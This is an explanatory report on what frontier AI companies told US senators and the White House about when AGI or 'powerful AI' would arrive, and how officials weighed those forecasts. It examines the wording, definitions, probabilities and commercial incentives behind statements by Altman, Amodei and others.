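# What frontier AI companies told governments about when powerful AI would arrive, and whether officials believed them

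## How AI companies inform governments, and what counts as a forecast

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have told governments when they expect AI to match or surpass leading human experts. Some of the dates they gave were only a year or two away. They gave these forecasts at Senate hearings, in written comments to the White House, and in private meetings with other officials. Governments have very little time to prepare if the companies are right, but officials who act on wrong forecasts could spend money and rewrite rules because of claims by companies that stood to gain from both.

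Three companies made most of the forecasts. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis co-founded it and has long spoken for it publicly.

All three have business with the governments they inform. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told senators that meeting demand for AI would take more chips, training data, energy and supercomputers. In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, tighter controls on chip exports, and AI assistance, which Anthropic sells, for practically every federal office worker. They differ on regulation. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models. Hassabis thinks that rules written before anyone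 understands the technology do more harm than having none, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives have worked with a political action committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policy. Investors also listen to these forecasts. Altman predicted that superintelligence would arrive in a couple of years while OpenAI was raising money and exploring a stock listing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. An official who hears a forecast from such a speaker has good reason to ask exactly what the speaker is predicting and what the speaker risks by being wrong.

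### AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no fixed meaning, even inside one company. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives a demanding definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, gives a vaguer one, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

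In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that AGI is "a weakly defined term" and offered a working definition: "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This is easier to satisfy than the definition in OpenAI's charter, because the system only has to match humans rather than outperform them, the fields need not make up most of the economy, and the system need not be autonomous. Altman's definition also sets no threshold for how complex the problems must be. He then immediately said that OpenAI was "confident" of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. A senator who had the charter's definition in mind would have heard a bigger claim than the one Altman made.

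The word has kept moving. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did, in the reading of heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*. Two months later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed among the company's goals a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, which sounds more like a product than a historical threshold. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

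Google DeepMind's researchers have used a more measurable standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) builds its safety plans around "Exceptional AGI", the fourth level of a scale that Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2023. A system reaches this level if it does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In principle, one could test this by choosing the tasks, recruiting skilled adults and comparing their results with the system's.

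Hassabis defines AGI differently. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. 程 explains that a model would receive only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and would have to derive, unaided, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. A model could plausibly outperform nearly every skilled adult on a long list of tasks and still fail this test. Two people at the same laboratory could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

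Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", and its definition is the most detailed of the lot. Anthropic listed four properties for the White House:

- intellectual ability at or above that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among them biology, mathematics and engineering;
- the use of every interface open to a person doing digital work, from text and video to mouse, keyboard and the internet;
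- the capacity to reason through a complex task alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would;
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A strict reading requires all four properties at once, so a model that proves hard theorems but can't stay on task through a week-long project does not qualify.

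Superintelligence lies beyond all of these. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, presented on its page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), concerns the transition to it. The Decoder reports that the paper defines a superintelligent system as one that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. This standard is hard to meet because it rises as the AI helping them improves, but OpenAI also described the transition as already under way. In January 2026 Amodei wrote of AI "better than humans at essentially everything", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) defines superintelligence more loosely as software that can outperform humans at all kinds of tasks. These descriptions share the idea of AI that is better than the best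 humans at nearly everything.

### The channels

Testimony to Congress leaves the fullest public record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a Senate witness generally files a written statement at least a day ahead and then summarises it aloud. Committees seldom limit the statement's length, and the company can choose its exact wording in advance. Senators then ask questions, in some committees for five minutes each. They often send more questions afterwards, which the witness can answer in writing. The committee must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days, and the printed record may include the written answers. Senators can vote to close a hearing for reasons set out in Senate rules, but the Congressional Research Service (2007) found that the vast majority stay open.

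Such testimony is usually not sworn. Most committees rarely require an oath at hearings about legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service. Oaths are more common in investigations and confirmation hearings.

A request for information (RFI) is an agency's published call for written comments, and anyone may answer. The important one here dates from February 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) sought ideas for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) made answering voluntary, limited responses to 15 pages, and ruled out their becoming binding contracts. It also required each respondent to declare that the document held no confidential or business-proprietary information. The government later put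 10,068 responses online, in NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* the request. A company's comment is therefore easy to find and quote, but it commits the company to very little. Because confidential material is banned, a company whose forecast rests on unreleased models can give its conclusion but must leave out the best evidence for it.

In a closed briefing, company staff meet officials in private. They can show unreleased results, and officials can press them on details, but the public learns of the meeting only if a participant talks or someone releases notes. A closed briefing is classified only if it involves secret government information under security rules, and then everyone in the room needs a clearance. In 2025 Anthropic was still asking the government to set up classified and unclassified channels between AI laboratories and the intelligence agencies, and to speed up clearances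 for industry staff.

Companies also demonstrate products to officials. Watching a model find a software flaw is more persuasive than reading that it can, but the company normally picks the task. A demonstration also shows only what a model does today, so any date given for the next model is still a forecast.

Testing agreements let officials check for themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models for the US Commerce Department under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Google DeepMind signed one in May 2026. Under the agreements, according to NIST's official announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government evaluators examine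 models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and can do so in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen. The announcement includes this count but not the results. Any changes companies make to their products in response are voluntary.

### What a false statement can cost

The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) describes the two relevant federal crimes. Perjury requires an oath or a written declaration made expressly under penalty of perjury, while the general false-statements law, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, requires neither. Each crime normally carries up to five years in prison. The fine under section 1001 can reach $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. Courts have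 convicted companies under section 1001, but rarely if ever for perjury.

Section 1001 applies generally in the executive branch, so a company that knowingly gave OSTP or CAISI a false test result could break it, whether in a written comment or a closed meeting. In Congress, the law covers only administrative matters, such as procurement, and investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. It is less clear whether it covers an unsworn witness at an ordinary hearing on possible legislation, because prosecutors would have to show that the hearing was such a review. A private conversation with a senator seems even less likely to be covered.

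The threat of prosecution is weak for forecasts, wherever they are made. Prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to deceive. A sincere prediction that fails is not a crime, so they would have to show that the speaker didn't believe the forecast, using something like an internal message in which an executive gave a quite different date. The Supreme Court has held that a literally true answer under oath is not perjury, however misleading it is. Section 1001 also doesn't require a company to volunteer its private estimates, because a charge of concealment requires a separate legal duty to disclose. Forecasters' main reason to be honest is their reputation, which can suffer only if someone can tell afterwards whether the forecast came true.

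### The four parts of a checkable forecast

A checkable forecast includes a capability, a date, a probability and any conditions. Company statements often leave out at least one of these.

The capability in a forecast needs a test that people on both sides would accept, and the definitions above show that such tests are rare. The forecast also needs a latest date by which the capability should arrive. Altman recalled in 2025 that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away. Even if AGI takes longer than that, nobody can show that the forecast was too early until 2116.

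The main difficulty in interpreting these statements is telling how likely the speaker thinks the event is, because ordinary verbs obscure it. In the hypothetical statement "AI that can run a chemistry laboratory alone could arrive as soon as 2027," the speaker gives only the earliest date that seems possible. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent can honestly say this, and the statement would not be wrong if 2027 passed without such a system. A speaker who instead says "We expect AI that can run a chemistry laboratory alone by 2027" thinks the event is more likely than not, so the absence of such a system by the end of 2027 would count against the forecast. A hurried official may well record both statements as forecasts for 2027.

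Stating a probability would remove the doubt. Forecasters commonly score a stated probability *p* by the squared error (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If the laboratory system fails to appear, a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.36 and one of 5 per cent scores 0.0025. A claim that the system "could" appear cannot be scored this way because it gives no *p*.

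The companies' statements range from confident to tentative. In his 2025 testimony, Altman made a "confident" forecast of AGI alongside softer ones that AI "may" bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026 and that robotics "could" raise productivity in 2027. Shah and colleagues called themselves highly uncertain and found powerful AI by 2030 "plausible", which rules out almost nothing. Altman and Pachocki named an unusually exact month, March 2028, but said only that OpenAI "may" by then have AI systems doing "a significant fraction" of its research. They gave no figure for the fraction, so the forecast is harder to check than the exact month suggests.

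The condition is the part of a forecast that speakers most often leave unstated. Amodei stated one in June 2026, when he called powerful AI "likely" if AI's scaling laws, the observed pattern by which capability rises with computing power, continue for "only a year or two longer". His forecast has all four parts: a capability with a published definition, a window from about mid-2027 to mid-2028, a probability above one half, and a condition. The condition also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong. If powerful AI has not appeared by the summer of 2028, Anthropic can answer that scaling slowed, and the forecast will count as a miss only if outsiders can establish that scaling did not slow.

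## First forecasts to senators and the Biden White House, 2023 and 2024

In 2025, Altman recalled a forecast that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. Brockman had given it aloud at a Senate hearing on AI in November 2016. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reported his view that general AI "could be" that far off, which is weaker than Altman's "probably". Brockman added that it was more useful to work on questions that people could already answer.

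In his written statement, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman gave no date for AGI and warned that advanced AI "has seemed just around the corner for decades". He wanted the government to forecast progress in AI and to measure it, so that officials could tell real advances from hype. He also wanted more public money for basic research. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory, and Brockman's range was too wide to give senators much reason to hurry.

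Brockman was less relaxed by June 2018, when he told two House subcommittees in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. It had grown 300,000-fold, compared with the 12-fold growth expected under Moore's law, which he took as a doubling every 18 months. He expected large yearly increases to continue for at least five more years. He did not know whether they would be enough for AGI, and thought it unwise to be very confident either way.

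Dr Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sat on the same panel. The GAO had just published a report on AI that drew on outside experts, and Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why Brockman expected AGI sooner than the report did. According to the US House's published record, Brockman pointed to the growth in computing and said of AGI that "we can't rule it out". Persons replied that many in the field were "mildly skeptical" about the pace. He said that human intelligence was hard to imitate and that nobody had properly defined it.

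The two men's statements are compatible, because both allow for a small chance of early AGI. Persons accepted that computing power was growing exponentially but doubted that this would make the problem easy. Neither man gave a probability, so it is unclear how far apart they were. Representative Bill Foster, who had used neural networks as a particle physicist in the 1990s, sided more with Brockman, because he thought faster computers would bring a huge leap even without better algorithms. He also complained that the GAO's experts had met a year earlier, so their opinions were already somewhat dated, and that Congress had too little technical expertise of its own to judge such questions.

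### Altman's testimony of May 2023

When Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, the senators were all already familiar with AI through ChatGPT. He testified under oath, as Amodei did in July, because the Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses.

In his opening statement, Altman made a policy request but did not say when powerful AI would arrive. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records him saying that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, though current systems could not. He expected models to become "increasingly powerful" and suggested that the government consider licensing and testing any model above a threshold of capability, which he did not specify. Such a rule makes most sense if much more capable models are on the way.

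The senators needed little persuading that AI was moving fast. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier. He did not know whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Richard Blumenthal, its Democratic chair, said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now faced the same choice. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, admitted that the Senate was designed to slow things down. Their regret over social media made them receptive to forecasts of how long they had to act on AI.

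### Amodei's two to three years

On 25 July 2023, Amodei warned the same subcommittee about biological weapons. He based the warning on a six-month study that Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts.

Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that a person can't find on Google or in textbooks, and the shortage of people who have it helps prevent attacks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described a study of whether AI could supply this knowledge. He reported that existing systems could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said that "a straightforward extrapolation" to the systems Anthropic expected in two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers added suitable safeguards.

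Amodei deliberately described the study only in general terms. He did not say how many steps the experts had examined, how many the models got right, or how the models compared with a search engine or a competent biology student. He had good reason to keep these details private, since a list of the steps AI can already explain would help an attacker, but senators had to take the finding on trust. The only outsider Amodei cited was Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who had raised some similar concerns before the Senate that March.

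His argument about pace was more open. He treated the power of an AI system as roughly the product of three things: the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying the low estimates and then the high ones gives the yearly growth:

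- low: 2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7
- high: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20

By this measure, AI systems would be 32 times as powerful after two years at the low rate, and 8,000 times as powerful after three years at the high rate.

These figures describe what goes into training. Estimating a date for biological weapons also requires knowing how much better a model must become to supply the missing steps, and how much a given increase in computing improves a model. Amodei's testimony includes neither number. The second matters a great deal, because Altman told the Senate in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If each tenfold increase in resources adds one equal increment of intelligence, Amodei's 32-fold growth adds 1.5 increments and his 8,000-fold growth adds 3.9. That is still rapid progress, but it sounds much less explosive than the original figures.

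Amodei had relevant experience, having helped to document the trend at OpenAI in 2018 and watched it continue since. He said that two years before the hearing people had thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke, and that by 2023 chatbots did so frequently. This is a fair reason to expect surprises. It does not show that the surprise in biology would take two or three years rather than one or six, so the forecast was an informed judgement that outsiders could not reproduce.

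The forecast also grew firmer during the afternoon. The full record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that Amodei dropped the words about safeguards when he summarised his statement aloud. Later, answering Blumenthal, he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", although he had written only of a substantial risk. A 20 per cent chance of a mass-casualty weapon would be a substantial risk without being likely. At the end he named calendar years, saying he would "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". Amodei gave no percentage to clarify which version he meant, so a senator could have left with any of them.

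He was vaguer about dangers from "truly autonomous" models, which he thought were further off than the biological ones, but perhaps not by much. He was more hopeful about science, and expected that AI might produce extraordinary insights across many fields within two to three years.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei asked the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers, which spies or criminals might steal. He also wanted every new model to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside experts and government security specialists. Finally, he asked the government to fund the science of testing through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a proposed public computing resource for researchers.

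The second request could have seriously hurt Anthropic's business. In his written testimony, Amodei acknowledged that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". A company only trying to impress investors would be unlikely to request rules that could delay its own products. But Anthropic specialised in safety testing and would probably have coped with such rules better than most competitors, so the request is only modest evidence of sincerity.

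Amodei also used the forecast to argue for making chips in the United States. When Hawley asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made, Amodei said new American factories would take perhaps five to seven years. He had described dangers two to three years away. If both estimates were right, the factories would come too late to help with the first dangerous models. This supported his case for moving quickly but also limited what the policy could achieve.

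### How senators received the warning

Blumenthal accepted the forecast almost entirely. He praised the witnesses' "objective, fact-based views" before they had spoken, and repeated Amodei's three drivers of progress (chips, speed and algorithms) as established fact. He also shortened the forecast of two to three years to two, and added that it might be less.

Later he applied the same period to "superhuman AI", which he said was "perhaps just a couple of years away", and he mistakenly thought all the witnesses agreed. Amodei had given that period for AI's help with biological weapons, and in reply he gently separated this from the risks of autonomous models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a professor in Montreal, was more direct, saying that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the timing and that such systems might take a few years or a couple of decades.

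Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported that Amodei had warned that AI was much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence. But at the hearing it was Bengio who said that leading researchers, himself included, had cut their estimates for human-level AI from decades or centuries to "a few years or decades".

Bengio gave senators a second opinion from someone who was not selling AI, which they rarely had. He told them that many academic researchers were a good yardstick because they had no commercial ties and had reputations to protect. His evidence supported Amodei's sense of urgency but not the precision of his forecast. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also thought progress was rapid, though he regarded language models as only one part of what AGI would require. Neither professor told the senators that he had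 checked Anthropic's biological study.

Hawley examined commercial interests most closely. He had Amodei confirm that Google had reportedly invested $300 million for at least a tenth of Anthropic, and asked whether Google planned to build Anthropic's assistant into its search engine. He said he had no doubt that AI would be good for the companies, and that he was not interested in their profits. He never suggested that these interests might have influenced the forecast. He worried that a few companies would control the technology, and a short timeline made that worry more pressing.

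In more than two hours, nobody on the subcommittee asked Amodei how likely the biological danger was, what evidence would change his mind, or how he had projected complete success by 2026 from partial success in 2023. Blumenthal came closest when he contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's reliance on graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise but wanted rules that could change as the science improved. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported alarm in both parties. Blumenthal wanted a new agency, and all three witnesses supported requiring AI companies to report failures.

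### Meetings behind closed doors

Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had already privately briefed a number of people in the government and at research institutes on its biological findings, "all of whom found our results disquieting". He offered any interested senator a fuller briefing. He did not name the officials, and the only account of their reaction comes from Anthropic. It is unclear from that account whether they accepted his dates or merely disliked what they saw.

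The Senate held more of its discussions in private that autumn. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three other senators held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended the first, along with critics of the industry and labour leaders, but reporters were not allowed in. Many participants released written statements, but without a transcript outsiders cannot tell which forecasts senators challenged. The four senators published a policy roadmap in May 2024 that did not adopt any company's date for AGI. They noted that experts disagreed about its meaning, and asked Senate committees to define the term and assess how likely AGI was.

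In August 2024, the technology news outlet The Information cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI had shown national security officials a model code-named Strawberry, which worked through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI released a model of this kind, o1-preview, on 12 September, so the technology was real. The public has no comparable confirmation of what the officials saw or what they thought of it.

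On the day of that release, Altman, Amodei and other technology executives met senior officials at the White House to discuss electricity and data centres. The White House announced the meeting and set up a task force to speed up construction. According to press reports, OpenAI also made a case to the administration for data centres that would each use 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. A forecast of better AI had become an argument for power stations, since a company that expects much more capable models can say it needs much more electricity if capability depends on computing. But companies would also want cheap and plentiful power if AI improved slowly and merely attracted more customers, so their demand for electricity is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

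### How Biden's officials weighed the companies' claims

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. His administration also created the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. Officials learned more from these measures about existing models than about the companies' forecasts.

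In a speech at the National Defense University in October 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the uncertainty about AI's development unprecedented and argued that the government had to prepare for every scenario. He did not commit to the companies' dates. An official who takes this view needs to believe only that Amodei or Altman might be right and that being unprepared would be very harmful. But preparing for every scenario gives little guidance on how much to spend or which dangers to tackle first.

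Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was more definite after leaving office. In a *New York Times* interview in March 2025, he said he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit. Altman gave the Senate a similar date two months later. Buchanan had no AI model to sell, so his agreement lends some support to the companies' predictions. It lends less than a fully independent forecast would, because any official had to base a judgement on models built by those same companies.

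## The January 2025 briefing and the three submissions to the White House

In a 25-minute phone call in January 2025, Altman told president-elect Donald Trump that the technology industry would achieve AGI during the coming administration, The Japan Times (2025) reported, citing three people familiar with the call. He said OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had agreed to build $100 billion worth of data centres across the country to reach AGI before Chinese competitors did. Later that month he stood beside Trump at the announcement of the project, Stargate, for which the companies now promised $500 billion.

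Altman had also said publicly at the start of the year that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was ready to turn to superintelligence, according to *What AGI hype means for Washington* (2025). So officials who came to see OpenAI's new technology at the end of January had reason to expect something remarkable.

### The briefing of 30 January

On 19 January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* raised expectations further. Its reporters wrote that people building the leading models expected a top company, possibly OpenAI, to announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" within weeks. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps, using other software as it goes.) They added that Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for government officials on 30 January. They gave three examples of what a super-agent might do:

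- design, test and deliver working payment software after a single instruction;
- assess a possible investment from thousands of sources, faster and better than a team of people;
- organise a company retreat, down to booking the dinner.

The reporters warned that investors had reason to exaggerate small advances, and that agents would fail commercially if customers couldn't trust them. They also quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who had just complained about "vague AI hype" and said that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. But unnamed sources in government and at AI companies told them that recent progress had exceeded projections. OpenAI made no on-the-record promise of super-agents in the article, so the term is evidence of what insiders were telling journalists, not of what the company had committed to.

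OpenAI had announced the meeting when it released an economic policy paper earlier in January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to unveil Ph.D.-level super-agents at the end of January*. It took place in a rented office near Capitol Hill. According to DFD's *Sam Altman's changing pitch to Washington* (2025), a DFD reporter attended alongside Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Senator Mike Rounds and Lynne Parker, a White House technology adviser. The New American's *The AI Deep State?*, an article hostile to OpenAI that relays Axios' reporting, adds the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, the former deputy Treasury secretary Wally Adeyemo and the former congressman Patrick McHenry.

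Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, gave the demonstration, which Axios (2025) described as off the record, but details came out within days. Weil showed a tool called Deep Research, which searches the web, follows leads from one page to the next and writes a report with citations. According to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI unveils AI tool that can do research online*, he asked it to help an imaginary Senate aide prepare for Albert Einstein's confirmation hearing as energy secretary. The tool produced an account of Einstein's background and personality, and five questions a senator might ask him. Weil told the audience that it could do research that would take a person "anywhere from 30 minutes to 30 days". The tool took between 5 and 30 minutes.

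Axios reported that OpenAI had never before previewed new technology for US officials ahead of a release. This seems to conflict with The Information's report, five months earlier, that OpenAI had demonstrated Strawberry to national security officials. Axios may have meant a preview for a broad political audience, or one of the two reports may have been wrong.

OpenAI also used the meeting to promote its business, announcing an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory for scientists there and at two other national laboratories. A Chinese competitor, DeepSeek, had just released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at much lower cost, and American technology shares had plunged. Audience members asked Altman whether OpenAI still needed so much computing power. He insisted that it did, and according to DFD, nobody challenged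 him at the time.

One guest, Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, afterwards called the event a "wholly unimpressive preview" of technology that other laboratories seemed to have demonstrated already. He had a point, since Google had released a research tool with the same name in December.

### Whether the product was a super-agent

OpenAI released the tool on 2 February to subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) described the tool's reports as "at the level of a research analyst", a more modest standard than a doctorate.

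Deep research was a good match for the investment analysis, one of Axios' three examples. It produced written reports, so it could not deliver finished payment software or book a dinner. About a week before the launch, OpenAI had released a separate agent that could order groceries and reserve restaurant tables, so a customer with both tools could have done part of the work of organising a retreat. Axios' sources probably knew what was coming. One unnamed insider had spoken of AI's ability "to do deep research at a scale and scope we haven't seen", which describes the product fairly and includes its name. The exaggeration was mostly in the words "Ph.D.-level" and "super".

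OpenAI's published test results were good but uneven. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, the model behind deep research answered 26.6 per cent correctly, compared with 9.1 per cent for o1, though it had the advantage of being able to browse the web and run code. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that require browsing and other tools, it scored 67.4 per cent at the first attempt, only slightly above the previous record of 63.6. A person with a doctorate in one subject would also fail most of an exam covering a hundred, so the low score on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't refute the label. But someone who hires an expert expects reliable answers in the expert's own field, and OpenAI warned that the tool sometimes invented facts, could mistake rumours for authoritative information and often failed to convey how uncertain its answers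 were. That last fault would trouble a Senate aide most, because the aide couldn't tell from the tool's apparent confidence which answers were wrong.

OpenAI also made a bigger claim to officials than to its customers. It wrote on the launch page that deep research did in tens of minutes what would take a person "many hours", and cited an internal evaluation in which experts judged that the tool had automated several hours of difficult work. It offered no evidence there for the 30 days that Weil had mentioned in Washington.

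Still, the tool was useful. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* describes an early independent trial in which the tool produced a 4,955-word report in five minutes, with real examples and an account of the trade-offs between strategies.

Axios said before the briefing that Weil would show several capabilities planned for the first quarter of 2025, but the published accounts describe only deep research in any detail. None of them mentions Altman repeating to the officials the forecast he had given Trump. The closest thing to a prediction is Altman's guess, reported in The New American, that "these things" would be a "single-digit percent" of the economic value OpenAI would pass to the US economy. He may have meant that agents would be a small part of something much larger. The remark has no date, and without a transcript nobody outside the room can tell how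 the officials understood it.

### The White House asks for ideas

Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January 2025, a week before the briefing, and the request for comments followed on 6 February. NITRD, the federal office that handled the responses, accepted them until 15 March. The government asked which policies should go into the plan but did not ask when anyone expected AGI, so each company decided whether to include a forecast and how exact to make it.

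NITRD (2025) published the 10,068 responses on 24 April. An official who spent ten minutes on each would have needed about 42 working weeks to read them, but the plan was finished by July. Many of the people involved must have relied on summaries, in which "could emerge as soon as" easily becomes "will emerge by". Officials also meant to use the responses to update the government's AI research strategy for the following three to five years. If Anthropic's forecast was right, powerful AI would arrive before that period ended.

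### "Could", "will" and "expect" at Anthropic

Anthropic was the only one of the three companies to give the White House a date for human-level AI, and it gave more than one. In the best-known sentence of its 6 March submission, it wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is only the earliest date it thought possible. The words "we anticipate" earlier in the sentence make the forecast sound more definite, but Anthropic anticipated only that such systems could emerge by then, so the forecast, taken literally, would not be wrong if powerful AI arrived in 2035.

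Anthropic was much bolder on the first page, where it wrote without a "could" or an "as soon as": "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." That claim would be plainly wrong if the technology had not been built by January 2029. Anthropic repeated the claim in its conclusion, with "we believe" in front.

The two statements are consistent if Anthropic thought that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 and would almost certainly arrive by January 2029. But the bold sentence comes before the definition of powerful AI, and the conclusion uses "extremely powerful AI technology" instead of the defined term. If the prediction failed, Anthropic could say in 2029 that it had meant something looser than the four properties. Most readers in 2025 would surely have assumed that it meant the same thing throughout.

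Anthropic used still firmer wording when it announced the submission on its website, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The company was now predicting what was likely, and it had shortened the period from "late 2026 or 2027", which runs to the end of December 2027, to one that ends within the first few months of that year. A journalist who read only the announcement would have reported a much riskier forecast than the one Anthropic had filed with the government.

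In the announcement, Anthropic attributed this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Amodei, its chief executive, had published in October 2024. The essay does not support it and contains almost no reasoning about when powerful AI would arrive. Amodei wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but that there were "also ways it could take much longer". He then set aside the question of timing, assumed that powerful AI would come reasonably soon, and spent the rest of the essay on the five to ten years after its arrival. He also warned that everything he was saying could easily be wrong. The submission itself cites the essay more carefully, as a fuller discussion of "these developments and their implications".

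Anthropic came closest to stating a probability in its statement after the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which dated a comparable level of capability "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". This wording is the most informative because it gives both an early date with modest confidence and a late date with high confidence. A month later, Anthropic instead gave the White House a deadline almost two years earlier than 2030, without the qualifier "almost".

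### A country with fewer geniuses

Anthropic also changed the definition of powerful AI, cutting the six properties in Amodei's essay to four in its submission to the White House. It left out the requirement that the computers used to train the model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It also left out the copies' ability to work independently or to collaborate on one task as people do.

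Anthropic loosened the criteria it kept from Amodei's essay. In the essay, powerful AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields, including writing, where Amodei says it could produce extremely good novels. For the White House, Anthropic required only "matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners and did not mention writing. It also required only that the model be able to use a computer, whereas Amodei had wanted it to do so with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.

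A system could therefore meet the submission's definition but not the essay's, so the forecast to the government is easier to fulfil. Anthropic nevertheless kept Amodei's image of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which the millions of copies make up the country. One model that equals a Nobel Prize winner and works at human speed would have far smaller effects on the economy or on military power.

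The shorter list may just have been an attempt to be brief, since the government limited responses to 15 pages. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published in January 2026, repeats his original definition, so any change of mind did not last.

### Anthropic's evidence

The only evidence Anthropic gave the White House for its predicted date was "current research trajectories". It did not say which measurements it meant, how fast they were rising or what level would count as powerful AI.

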